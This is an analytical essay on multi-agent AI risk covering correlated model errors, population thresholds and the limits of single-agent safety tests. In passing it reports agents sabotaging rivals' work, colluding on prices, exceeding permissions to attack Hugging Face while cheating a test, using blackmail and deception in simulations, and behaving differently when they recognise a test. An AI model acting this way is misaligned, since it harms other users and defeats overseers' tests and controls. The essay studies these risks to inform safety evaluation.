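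Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If a model completes n separate tasks without failing, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Even if none of 54,000 tasks had been flagged, the failure rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, ten million tasks a day would produce more than 500 failures a day.

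### Tests without the shared medium

Many tests of AI agents place a single agent in an environment that no other agents are changing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 sets of safety tests and found that they concentrate on sandboxes, closed-off computer environments where an agent's actions can't reach anything real. This isolation is a sensible precaution, but it usually also removes the traffic, prices and messages that other agents would produce.

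Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote small programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A lone agent using the same program would probably have got its job done, and a tester might have marked the run as a success. But without a matching run of one agent, we can't tell how much capacity the crowding wasted.

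### Copies of one model can fail together

Suppose 1,000 agents each carry out one task at the same moment, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing. On average one of them fails. The chance of a mass failure depends on whether the failures have separate causes or a shared one.

If the failures are independent, the chance of exactly k failures is close to e^(−1)/k!. For ten failures, that is about 1 in 10 million, and the chance of ten or more is only slightly higher. If every failure has the same cause, either no agent fails or all 1,000 do. The middle row of the table is for agents that each have a 0.01 per cent risk of failing from a shared cause and a 0.09 per cent risk of failing independently.

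| Cause of failure | Average number failing | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each agent | 1 | About 1 in 9 million | Practically none |
| One-tenth of the risk shared | 1 | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Entirely shared | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When agents share a tenth of their failure risk, ten or more failures become over 900 times as likely. Yet a tester who measures one agent's failure rate gets 0.1 per cent in all three cases.

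The tester could learn more by repeating each failed task. If the model usually succeeds the second time, the failure was mostly chance, and copies of the model will tend to fail independently. If it fails every time, something in the task causes the failure, and every copy given the same task will probably fail too.

Copies of a model that share a fault fail at the same time only if they encounter its trigger at the same time. If the trigger is an unusual invoice, the fault would show up at one company today and another next month. But a particular date, or an update to software that all the agents use, could stop them all at once.

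Anthropic saw copies of a model behave very similarly when their circumstances matched. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave their separate working versions of the program the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated game where players could cooperate or betray one another, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed at the same time, which reduced their total reward. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and come from different companies.

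### Different models also share errors

Using models from several companies gives less protection than it would if their errors were unrelated, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of models. On the first, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. On the second, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

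Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are tempting to any reader. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by comparing the errors of each pair among 38 models with the errors the other models made on the same questions. They also measured how similar two models' ordinary writing was by compressing their responses together, since texts that share more patterns compress into a smaller file, and corrected for how often each character appeared. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar. A buyer could therefore use ordinary output to pick models that are less likely to fail together, though the relationship is modest and nobody has yet shown that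 models chosen this way make a safer group.

The newest models share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

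To see how much a second opinion is worth at that correlation, take two judges that are each wrong 8 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.6 per cent of questions. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on nearly 5 per cent. Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the actual number and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 carry about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/0.56, or 1.8. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small models that anyone can download, so a mixed panel gave more independent evidence. It was still slightly less accurate than the three leading models voting by themselves, 91.5 per cent against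 93.3, because the small models made many more mistakes.

Knowing how often each pair of models fails together also isn't enough to work out how often a whole group will. Suppose three models answer four equally common kinds of question. In one pattern, all three fail on the first kind, and a different model fails alone on each of the others. In a second pattern, none fails on the first kind, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both patterns, each model fails on half the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first pattern and never in the second.

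*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures it with 67 models. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3 per cent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 per cent, and a mistake in a problem's official answer would also make every model appear wrong.

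Other results vary a lot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, against 0.1 to 0.3 for people. That method exaggerates shared faults because it counts the unpredictability of events as error. Two ideal forecasters who both gave every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, but an average of 0.90 among weaker models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, against 90.5 per cent for the best one, though including weaker models would have lowered the vote's accuracy even without shared errors.

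All of these studies compare models' answers to questions. They make it doubtful that switching providers removes correlated failure, but they don't measure how often agents from different companies would take the same harmful action.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring at twenty firms, each of which used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, since every firm had the same job description. But if the models wrongly reject someone, applying to more firms helps that person much less than it would if the rankings were unrelated.

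Shared errors also matter when a person checks an AI system's work. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that isolated tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a laboratory worker spots 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant independently spots 70 per cent, both miss only 6 per cent. An assistant that fails a 70 per cent pass mark could therefore still make the laboratory safer. However, the 6 per cent figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that the two make independent errors. If the assistant overlooked everything the worker overlooked, 20 per cent of hazards would still get through.

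### Other agents change the conditions

A model's test results apply to conditions like those in the test, and a population of agents can create different conditions. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision such as whom to hire. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos 5, chose correctly in about 85 per cent of cases, and groups of its other models in 17 to 36 per cent. Testing a single agent doesn't measure whether agents will share what they know or give enough weight to a lone dissenter.

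Agents can also get in one another's way. In another experiment, Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Each agent's work kept disappearing, which wouldn't have happened if it had been working alone. All the models tested soon began to sabotage their rivals, for example by disabling their accounts or running programs that repeatedly shut down their work. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of 120 trials. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials ended by force or never settled. A model that behaves this way isn't harmless in every setting, but a test without interference wouldn't reveal that.

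Conflicts between agents can become more common simply because there are more agents. When Anthropic had agents build a game together, the share of proposed changes that were accepted into the shared program fell as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, and it fell steeply for two older models. Suppose that while a change waits to be accepted, each other agent has a 1 per cent chance of altering the same lines of code. About 91 per cent of changes would avoid a conflict in a group of 10, but only about 45 per cent would in a group of 80, even if every agent wrote equally good code. Newer models got most of their changes accepted, in two cases largely by staying out of one another's files.

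### Testing one agent against a simulated medium

Engineers can often predict a crowd hazard by testing one member of the crowd. From the force one walker exerts on a swaying treadmill and the damping of a bridge, they can estimate how many walkers would set the bridge swaying. By measuring how much one car amplifies or damps the speed changes of the car ahead, they can tell whether a line of such cars will amplify a disturbance. On this view, tests of a single AI model miss the hazard because testers hold the shared medium constant, and the remedy is to vary the medium during the test.

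The same method could work for AI agents. In an example with invented figures, agents send jobs to a shared computer and send more requests when they have to wait. A tester delays one agent's jobs by different amounts and finds that it makes 1 request a minute with no delay and 0.2 more for each second of waiting:

r = 1 + 0.2d,

where r is its requests per minute and d the delay in seconds. The computer's operator finds that each extra request per minute adds 0.05 seconds to the delay. With N agents, d = 0.05Nr, and putting the two together gives

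r = 1 / (1 − 0.01N).

| Agents | Requests per agent per minute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.05 seconds |
| 50 | 2 | 5 seconds |
| 90 | 10 | 45 seconds |
| 99 | 100 | About 8 minutes |
| 100 or more | Grow without limit | Grows without limit |

A tester would learn almost nothing from watching one agent use the real computer, because the agent's own requests raise its rate by only 1 per cent. Adding an artificial delay of ten seconds triples the rate, which is easy to measure. From that measurement and the operator's figure, the tester can predict a critical number of 100 without running two agents together.

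Flint and colleagues similarly predicted the behaviour of large groups in the naming game from one model's recorded choices. A suitable test of one agent can sometimes predict what happens when agents interact, so Li and colleagues go too far when they say that single-agent safety tests cannot do this.

### Why the method is less reliable for AI agents

An AI agent may respond to delays, prices, error messages, the opinions of other agents and the wording of a document. Ten such conditions at five levels each give nearly 10 million combinations, so the tester has to guess which ones matter. Bridge engineers know what to vary because a deck sways in a few directions, yet even they measured the sideways response properly only after the Millennium Bridge had swayed.

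Agents also adapt. The calculation above assumes that an agent keeps adding 0.2 requests for each second of delay, but in Anthropic's experiment the agents wrote programs that made 30 requests a second, or 1,800 a minute. Even a careful measurement at short delays could miss a jump like that. An agent's memory, its instructions or a new version of the model may change how it responds to delay again after the test.

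Communication is even harder to simulate. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the researchers gave them a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without it, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. A tester could send a single agent invented messages from its rivals, but would have to predict what those rivals would write, which is part of what the tester is trying to learn. One agent's message can also give hundreds of others a new idea.

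A model may also behave differently if it recognises a simulation as a test. OpenAI lists such awareness as a limitation of its Astra results. For these reasons, a test against a simulated medium is much better at finding a group hazard than at ruling one out.

### What developers and governments test now

After a group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in 0 per cent. Such testing is a reasonable way to reduce the danger, because agents that stay within their permissions can't join an attack of that kind. It doesn't cover hazards in which every agent stays within its permissions, such as too many requests for the same computer. The meaning of a 0 per cent score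 also depends on the number of trials, since 300 trials without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 per cent.

Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A group of agents is a new setting for a model that was tested alone, so the caution applies there too.

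A score for several agents working together may measure capability rather than safety. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 86.57 per cent for a multi-agent version and 83.73 per cent for a single agent on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, which shows that a team can be slightly more capable. Anthropic's experiments with job queues and rival programmers are much more relevant to safety, and the company warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might combine into harmful results.

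Safety tests of single agents can also rank the same models differently. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four sets of tests, and agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The tests covered three kinds of risk, so their rankings didn't have to match, but a good result on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on the others, and even weaker evidence of how a population of agents will behave.

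Governments have started to treat interaction between agents as a separate risk. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) summarise the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. According to their summary, the report finds that people have fewer chances to step in when agents fail, and that interactions between agents add further risks. Reid and colleagues also list the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

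### What whole-system tests cost and miss

If testers run many agents together, they don't have to guess how the agents will affect one another, but this takes a lot of machine time. Each of Anthropic's game-building agents had its own virtual machine for 12 hours, so one run with 80 agents used 960 machine-hours. Repeating that run for five models, with three sets of instructions each, would take 14,400 machine-hours.

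Testing a group for rare failures takes many agent runs, because each run of the whole group counts as only one trial. To be 95 per cent confident that a group of 1,000 agents fails less than 1 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 300 group runs without a failure, or 300,000 agent runs. The result would apply only to that mixture of agents. Ten models can form 1,023 different combinations, before anyone varies the number of copies or their instructions.

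A trial can also be too small. In the job-queue example, 50 agents would wait five seconds, an inconvenience that gives little sign of what happens at 100. A trial that uses copies of one model may overstate the risk of correlated failure, because the copies may behave more alike than a real population would. It may also understate the risk by leaving out the one company's agent that sets off the others.

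Reid and colleagues distinguish systems by how much control anyone has over the agents in them, which affects who could test those agents together. A company can test its own agents together whenever it likes. Several companies that share a marketplace can do so if their rules require it. On the open internet, no single organisation governs all the agents, so nobody can assemble them for a trial, and new ones keep arriving.

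Testing agents in large numbers can itself cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so testers need strong barriers between a large group of agents and the outside world. But stronger barriers make the test less like the shared systems in which the agents will work.

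## Are sudden risks from AI likelier in deployed populations than in single models?

AI can become more dangerous because models grow more capable or because more agents are in use. The argument for watching populations depends on the claim that harm can appear abruptly as more coupled agents come into use, even if the models' abilities stay the same and every model has passed its single-model tests.

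The claim that sudden risks are likelier in deployed populations requires harm that stays near zero as the number of agents rises and then jumps, as the sway did on the Millennium Bridge's north span. Harm that grows steadily doesn't support the claim, because it can be predicted from measurements of one agent. For example, if each agent has a one-in-a-million chance per day of deleting something important, a million agents cause about one such loss a day, and two million cause about two.

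In some systems, growth alone would not make a population easier to tip, because the share of agents pushing for change matters more than their number. According to *Indirect tipping*, the minority needed to overturn a convention settles at a fixed share as the population grows. If that share is 10 per cent, ten agents can convert a group of 100, but converting a group of 10,000 takes 1,000.

### How more agents could bring a sudden change

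Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of AI agents fail. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even though some could do better without making others worse off. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

Many of these failures need only two agents. In one of the group's experiments, a model trained on American driving rules moved right to let emergency vehicles pass, while a model trained on Indian rules moved left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. Each rule works well when everyone follows it, so the hazard comes from combining the two, but there is no critical number of agents at which it appears.

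Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and security weaknesses. Network effects and destabilising dynamics are the most relevant to thresholds. A gradual change in the connections between agents, or the arrival of new agents, can suddenly alter how a whole network behaves.

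A standard result about random networks shows how risk can rise suddenly as a population of agents grows. Suppose any two agents in a company have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being able to exchange files. With 500 agents, each has 0.5 links on average, and the largest connected cluster contains only a few per cent of them. With 1,500 agents, each has 1.5 links on average, and the largest cluster contains 58 per cent. With 2,000, it contains 80 per cent. A large cluster begins to form when agents average one link each, which here happens at 1,000 agents. Past that number, a corrupted file that could previously have reached only a small group may be able to reach most of the company's agents.

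Destabilising dynamics include feedback loops, such as those behind the flash crash, and *chaos*, in which tiny initial differences lead to completely different outcomes. Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical work in which chaos becomes the norm as the number of learning agents grows, but in 2025 they knew of no case of it among the most advanced AI systems.

Selection can make a population of agents behave worse even if no model changes. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for games in which each player gains by being selfish but the group gains if everyone holds back. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users who were earning more. When the users' agents played in larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total rewards were low.

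In one of the games, each player has 1 unit and may contribute it to a common fund, which is doubled and split equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 2 units, but if nobody does, each keeps only 1. In a group of 4, a contributor gets back half a unit from her own contribution, so contributing costs her 0.5 units. In a group of 64, it costs her 0.97. The incentive to keep the money rises smoothly with group size, so it can explain poorer results in larger groups but not a sudden jump.

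The rules of another game set a sharp limit on the share of agents that can be greedy. Agents harvest a forest that regrows after each round. A restrained agent takes half of its equal share of the trees, and a greedy agent takes all of it. If a fraction x of the agents is restrained, x/2 of the forest remains after the harvest. A small forest then regrows to about three times what remains, so its size changes by a factor of 3x/2 each round. It can survive only if more than two-thirds of the agents are restrained.

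| Agents that hold back | Long-run size of the forest |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% of full size |
| 80% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 65% | Nothing left |

In the table, each share stays fixed for many rounds. Adding agents is harmless in this game as long as enough of them hold back. But if users copy whoever earns more, the share of agents that hold back can fall towards the limit without anyone intending to destroy the forest.

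### Could general ability first appear in a group?

A group of agents might also acquire abilities that none of its members has. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear this way. They call an AGI made of many less capable agents "patchwork AGI".

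Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of agents writing a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, another writes code to analyse trends, and a coordinating agent assembles the results into a report that no single member could have written. The researchers expect such arrangements to spread because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs, while a cheap specialist is often good enough.

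Such a network could gain general ability gradually, as it accumulates skills, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better system for assigning tasks. Slow progress in finding agents for individual skills can also produce a much faster rise in the network's ability to complete whole jobs. Suppose a job needs ten skills, and the network can find a suitable agent for each one with probability q. The chance of finding all ten is q¹⁰. The network can therefore do the job 11 per cent of the time when q is 0.8, 35 per cent when it is 0.9, and 90 per cent when it is 0.99.

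Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could emerge more slowly if connecting new agents to businesses remains difficult, because the network would stay sparse. If common standards make connecting them very easy, the network could grow faster than people can build safeguards for it. They also warn that nobody may recognise a patchwork AGI straight away, since no company would have released it as a product.

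The hypothesis is coherent, but the paper supports it with argument rather than experiment. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of collective abilities and goals speculative, and in 2025 they knew of no example among advanced agents that posed an obvious risk. Part of the case also depends on the weaknesses of single models, which have since shrunk. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could manage software tasks that would take a skilled person less than three hours. In May 2026 METR estimated that figure at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

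Better models may make some patchworks of specialist models unnecessary. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) varied the models' ability and the group's rules separately in artificial settings. Better rules helped when the group was failing to gather or maintain usable shared information, but they lost their advantage when a stronger model could do the same work directly. A single capable model could reach general ability before a network of specialists does, or it could be the coordinating agent that suddenly makes the network work.

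### The case for worrying about single models

Developers' danger thresholds mostly concern what one model can do, such as whether it could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. This is some evidence that informed people expect trouble from single models. But developers also need thresholds they can measure, and no developer can count all the agents that its own agents will encounter.

Thresholds for single models can also miss what models do in combination. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers split the job of writing insecure code between a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker model with its safeguards removed. Each model succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time. This shows that adding up single-model results can be misleading. But the experiment used only two models, directed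 by a person towards a harmful goal, so it doesn't show that larger numbers of models bring sudden harm.

A more serious objection is that a capable model can do harm on its own. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which leading models used blackmail and deception when these helped them achieve a goal. The paper argues for governing agents as a group, partly because well-behaved agents can drift into collusion that an audit of each agent would miss. But the other two problems it describes arise inside a single model, which may develop aims its developer didn't intend and may disregard its safety rules to pursue them.

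Single agents can also fail abruptly. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) reports tests of language-model agents acting alone on long tasks in three simulated settings. The agents worked reliably until they had too many facts to track, or the facts depended too much on one another, and then their performance fell sharply. In real use, other agents could contribute to this kind of failure, because each change they make to a shared project gives an agent more to track.

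Testing a single model before release can often reveal dangers in that model, but not hazards that arise only when many agents act together. However, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass and then cause harm unexpectedly. Sudden harm can therefore come from a single model that passed its tests, as well as from a population.

### Can a population steady itself?

Large populations can also damp disturbances. If agents differ, some may buy while others sell, or stop while others continue. Hammond and colleagues say they almost entirely leave out such benefits, including greater robustness, so we can't tell from their list of risks whether groups are more dangerous overall.

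*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested how diversity among agents affects overloading of a shared resource. Seven small language models repeatedly decided whether to try to use a resource with room for only some of them, such as a charging station. Mixed groups that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than a simple baseline of identical agents when fewer than half could fit, and less often when more than half could. The switch came at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents. For a station with five places, diverse learning agents should therefore do better than the baseline in groups of fewer than about ten and worse in larger ones.

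The baseline had an unfair advantage, so this result may not contradict the idea that diversity damps disturbances. Johnson set each baseline agent's chance of trying to the number of places divided by the number of agents, so in effect these agents knew the limit. With one place and seven agents, each tries one time in seven, which works out to overloading the resource 26 per cent of the time. The most sophisticated group, which did not know the limit, overloaded it 91.5 per cent of the time.

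A fairer comparison is between mixed and identical groups that both learned from experience. When places were scarce, identical models that learned did worst, because all seven could act together. The most sophisticated group usually split into two opposing factions of three and one lone agent. The variance in demand is proportional to the sum of the squared faction sizes, which is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 for that split, 7² = 49 if all seven move together, and 7 if they act independently. Diversity therefore appears to help, but much less than independence would.

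Disagreement can also limit a group's size. De Marzo and colleagues let a group of 150 Llama agents split whenever its members failed to agree on an arbitrary choice. The group kept splitting until the subgroups were small enough to agree, and one subgroup of 25 agreed quickly. The newer models in Itkin's tests have no such limit.

Competition damps disturbances only while somebody is willing to act differently, and in the flash crash many of the usual buyers withdrew together.

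### How much does a clean record prove?

Wide use of AI has produced few clear cases of harmless agents becoming dangerous through numbers alone. Willis and colleagues mention that programs gathering training data for language models took down some small code-hosting websites by sending far more requests than the sites could handle. That harm came from a population sharing a resource, but it looks more like overload than feedback. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, but many of them were already trying to cheat on a test.

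This record is weaker evidence of safety than the number of users suggests. If ten million people each use a chat assistant separately, most of those assistants don't affect one another, and only agents that have affected one another through the same medium count towards a critical number. Even when many agents do interact, their good behaviour below the critical number doesn't show how they will behave above it, as Arup's engineers warned about bridges.

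A clean record is still some evidence of safety, and an example with invented odds shows how much. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain kind of agent has no critical number. The other 50 per cent is spread evenly over the ten doublings from 1,000 agents to about a million, so each doubling has a 5 per cent chance of containing the critical number. The population then grows safely through five doublings, to 32,000.

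The chance that there is no critical number has now risen from 50 to 67 per cent. But the chance that the next doubling will reach one has also risen, from 5 to 6.7 per cent, because the sizes already passed have been ruled out. A failure would probably also do more damage, since the next doubling adds 32,000 agents and the first added only 1,000. Observing the same 32,000 agents for another year would change these odds very little, unless the danger takes a long time to develop or needs a rare event to set it off.

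### Why the two risks multiply

On this evidence, the dangers of single models are better documented, but developers' current tests are more likely to miss a hazard that depends on the number of agents. The two risks are connected because changing the model also changes the critical number of agents.

In the damping formula, the danger depends on Nσ, the number of agents multiplied by the strength of each one's response. Suppose a population is at 75 per cent of its critical number. Adding a fifth more agents would bring it to 90 per cent. So would a new version of the model that made each agent respond a fifth more strongly, because the critical number would fall. Both changes together would bring the population to 108 per cent, and disturbances would grow. The team testing the new model and the team planning the expansion could each correctly report that its own change was safe.

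A company can also switch all its agents to a new version at once, whereas people walk onto a bridge one by one. A population could then suddenly pass its critical number even if the number of agents stayed the same.

Different models produce different group behaviour. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a repeated cooperation game and passed successful strategies to later generations. Groups of Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4 agents started at about 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60 per cent. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, changing the model also changed the load at which a single agent failed.

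A better model won't necessarily make a population safer. Johnson reports that GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the smaller models when another researcher put them into the same resource game. But in Anthropic's experiment with rival programmers, the strongest model was much better at reaching a truce. Developers would need to measure how each new model affects the group.

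In practice, the ability of AI models and the number deployed tend to rise together, because people use capable models more and trust them with more connected work. After a real accident, it could be hard to establish which increase had caused it.

### Three settings compared

The danger of having many agents varies greatly with how they are connected. The table compares three uses of AI. Its entries are judgements based on how such systems usually work. "Delay" means how long one agent's action takes to affect the others.

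| | Trading agents | Agents sharing code and data stores | Separate chat assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | Strong, because every trade can move the price | Strong within a project, weaker between companies | Weak, mostly through people and published text |
| Delay | Milliseconds to minutes | Seconds to hours | Days to months |
| Similarity | High if firms use similar strategies or the same model | Often very high, since many are copies | High in the model, lower in users and tasks |
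| Damping | Buyers and sellers with different aims, trading halts | Access limits, reviews, backups | People who question or ignore an answer |

Trading agents combine strong coupling with short delays, so a feedback loop can run many times before anyone notices. But people who run markets have long experience of such failures, and exchanges can already halt trading. Agents that share code and data may be more worrying, because their coupling is often strong but the damping depends on what each company has chosen to install. A mistake in a shared file can also remain after the agent that made it stops, whereas a price often recovers once the selling ends.

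Separate chat assistants are much less likely to have a critical number. Their main danger is correlated failure. If a model gives a million people the same bad medical advice, the harm is very large, but a tester could find the fault by asking one copy the right question. The danger would change if the assistants began to book, buy and negotiate with one another for their users, because they would then be much more strongly coupled.

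### Where the comparison with a bridge breaks down

Unlike walkers on a swaying bridge, AI agents can have goals that a failing system helps them meet. In Johnson's game with one place for seven agents, those that mostly followed their own model's forecast were on the winning side 84 per cent of the time, while the resource was overloaded in more than 90 per cent of rounds. An operator with such agents would have little reason to pay for a remedy. Agents with goals may also look for ways around a limit, as Anthropic's agents did in the job-queue experiment.

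AI agents can also communicate, so one agent can send an instruction that others repeat, whereas each walker on a bridge removes only a small, fixed amount of its damping, however many others are on it. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation of up to a million agents in which a single hostile image spread through ordinary exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the population. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million. Communication can also help, because agents can warn one another or agree to take turns, which is hard for walkers steadying themselves on a moving deck.

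The most important difference for prediction is that AI agents have no measured constant like σ. Even for walkers, σ is an average that varies with the bridge and the pace. A language model's response can change with the phrasing of a message. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) reports that the number of messages each agent could read determined where a group tipped from one opinion to another, and that the wording of the claim determined whether there was a tipping point at all. The study predicted tipping points from measurements of how agents respond, and a second model tipped where predicted. So researchers can measure something like σ, but they may have to repeat the measurement for each model, medium and message.

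How strongly a model follows the majority can also change with the size of the group. In Itkin's measurements, GPT-4o had a majority force of about 7, compared with 1.9 for a DeepSeek model. Yet only GPT-4o's majority force weakened enough in large groups to prevent agreement, so comparing the two models in small groups would have led to the wrong prediction.

An average works well for a crowd on a bridge span because everyone responds to the same moving deck. Itkin found that a simple model of the average agent is similarly accurate when all agents see the same figure for the whole population, such as an inflation rate. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of agents, so the error with 10,000 agents is a tenth of the error with 100. But if agents see only their own community's news, the error stops shrinking however many agents there are, so predicting what the population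 will do also requires knowing which agents see what.

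## Can gradual adoption find the danger point before harm is done?

People who run AI agents could raise the number of agents in small steps, watch what happens after each one, and lower it if trouble starts, without knowing the critical number beforehand. A sound engineer can do the same with a microphone, turning the volume up slowly and then down at the first whistle of feedback. Arup's engineers found the north span's threshold in a similar way, by adding walkers until the sway grew.

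### Ninety-seven steps

Suppose a company has 100 agents sharing one medium and wants to reach 1,000,000. Each week it adds 10 per cent more, unless the previous week brought signs of trouble. After n steps it has 100 × 1.1ⁿ agents, so it reaches a million when

n = ln(10,000) / ln(1.1) ≈ 96.6.

That means 97 steps, or almost two years. If the population is stable at one step and unstable at the next, the critical number lies between them, so the company has passed it by at most 10 per cent, whether that number is 300 or 700,000.

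| Increase per step | Steps from 100 to 1,000,000 | Time at one step a week | Largest possible overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 189 | 3.6 years | 5% |
| 10% | 97 | 1.9 years | 10% |
| 25% | 42 | 10 months | 25% |
| 100% | 14 | 3 months | 100% |
| 900% | 4 | 1 month | 900% |

Growth of 10 per cent a week multiplies the population by 142 in a year. A service that doubles its customers in a year grows by only 1.3 per cent a week. Steady growth in demand may therefore be slower than the schedule allows, and the greater risk comes from sudden jumps. A company that opens a product to ten times as many customers in one day skips about 24 weekly steps.

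The limit on the overshoot is a percentage, so at 500,000 agents the next step still adds 50,000. The company could take smaller steps as the population grows, but adoption would then take longer.

### Small steps leave time to react

The size of each step in adoption also affects how quickly trouble develops. The table uses the natural damping of the Millennium Bridge's north span and a critical number of 160 walkers.

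| Walkers above the critical number | Sway doubles in | Sway grows from 1 mm to 20 mm in |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 10% | 2.4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100% | 14 seconds | 1 minute |

People need about a minute to walk across the span. If the crowd is 10 per cent above the critical number, stewards can stop new arrivals and clear the deck long before the sway becomes severe, but if it is twice the critical number, the sway reaches 20 mm while people are still walking off.

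Very small overshoots are harder to notice. If the stewards wait only 20 minutes between steps, a crowd that is 1 per cent too large won't even have doubled its sway before they add another 10 per cent.

Pausing between additions matters more than keeping each addition small. In their main simulations, Belykh and colleagues added one walker every 20 seconds. At that rate, with the values in the table, a sway of 1 mm at the critical number would not reach 20 mm until about 190 people were walking, 19 per cent above the critical number. With a new walker every 10 seconds, about 204 people would be walking by the time the sway reached 20 mm.

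A weekly schedule for AI agents has the same weakness if the harm takes longer than a week to show. Suppose pricing agents drift into collusion and customers notice after ten weeks. By then the population is 2.6 times as large as when the collusion began. But if the trouble develops within minutes, as in the flash crash, only an automatic halt can respond in time. The stepwise method works only if the trouble develops slowly enough for someone to respond and quickly enough to appear before the next step.

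### Estimating the critical number from below

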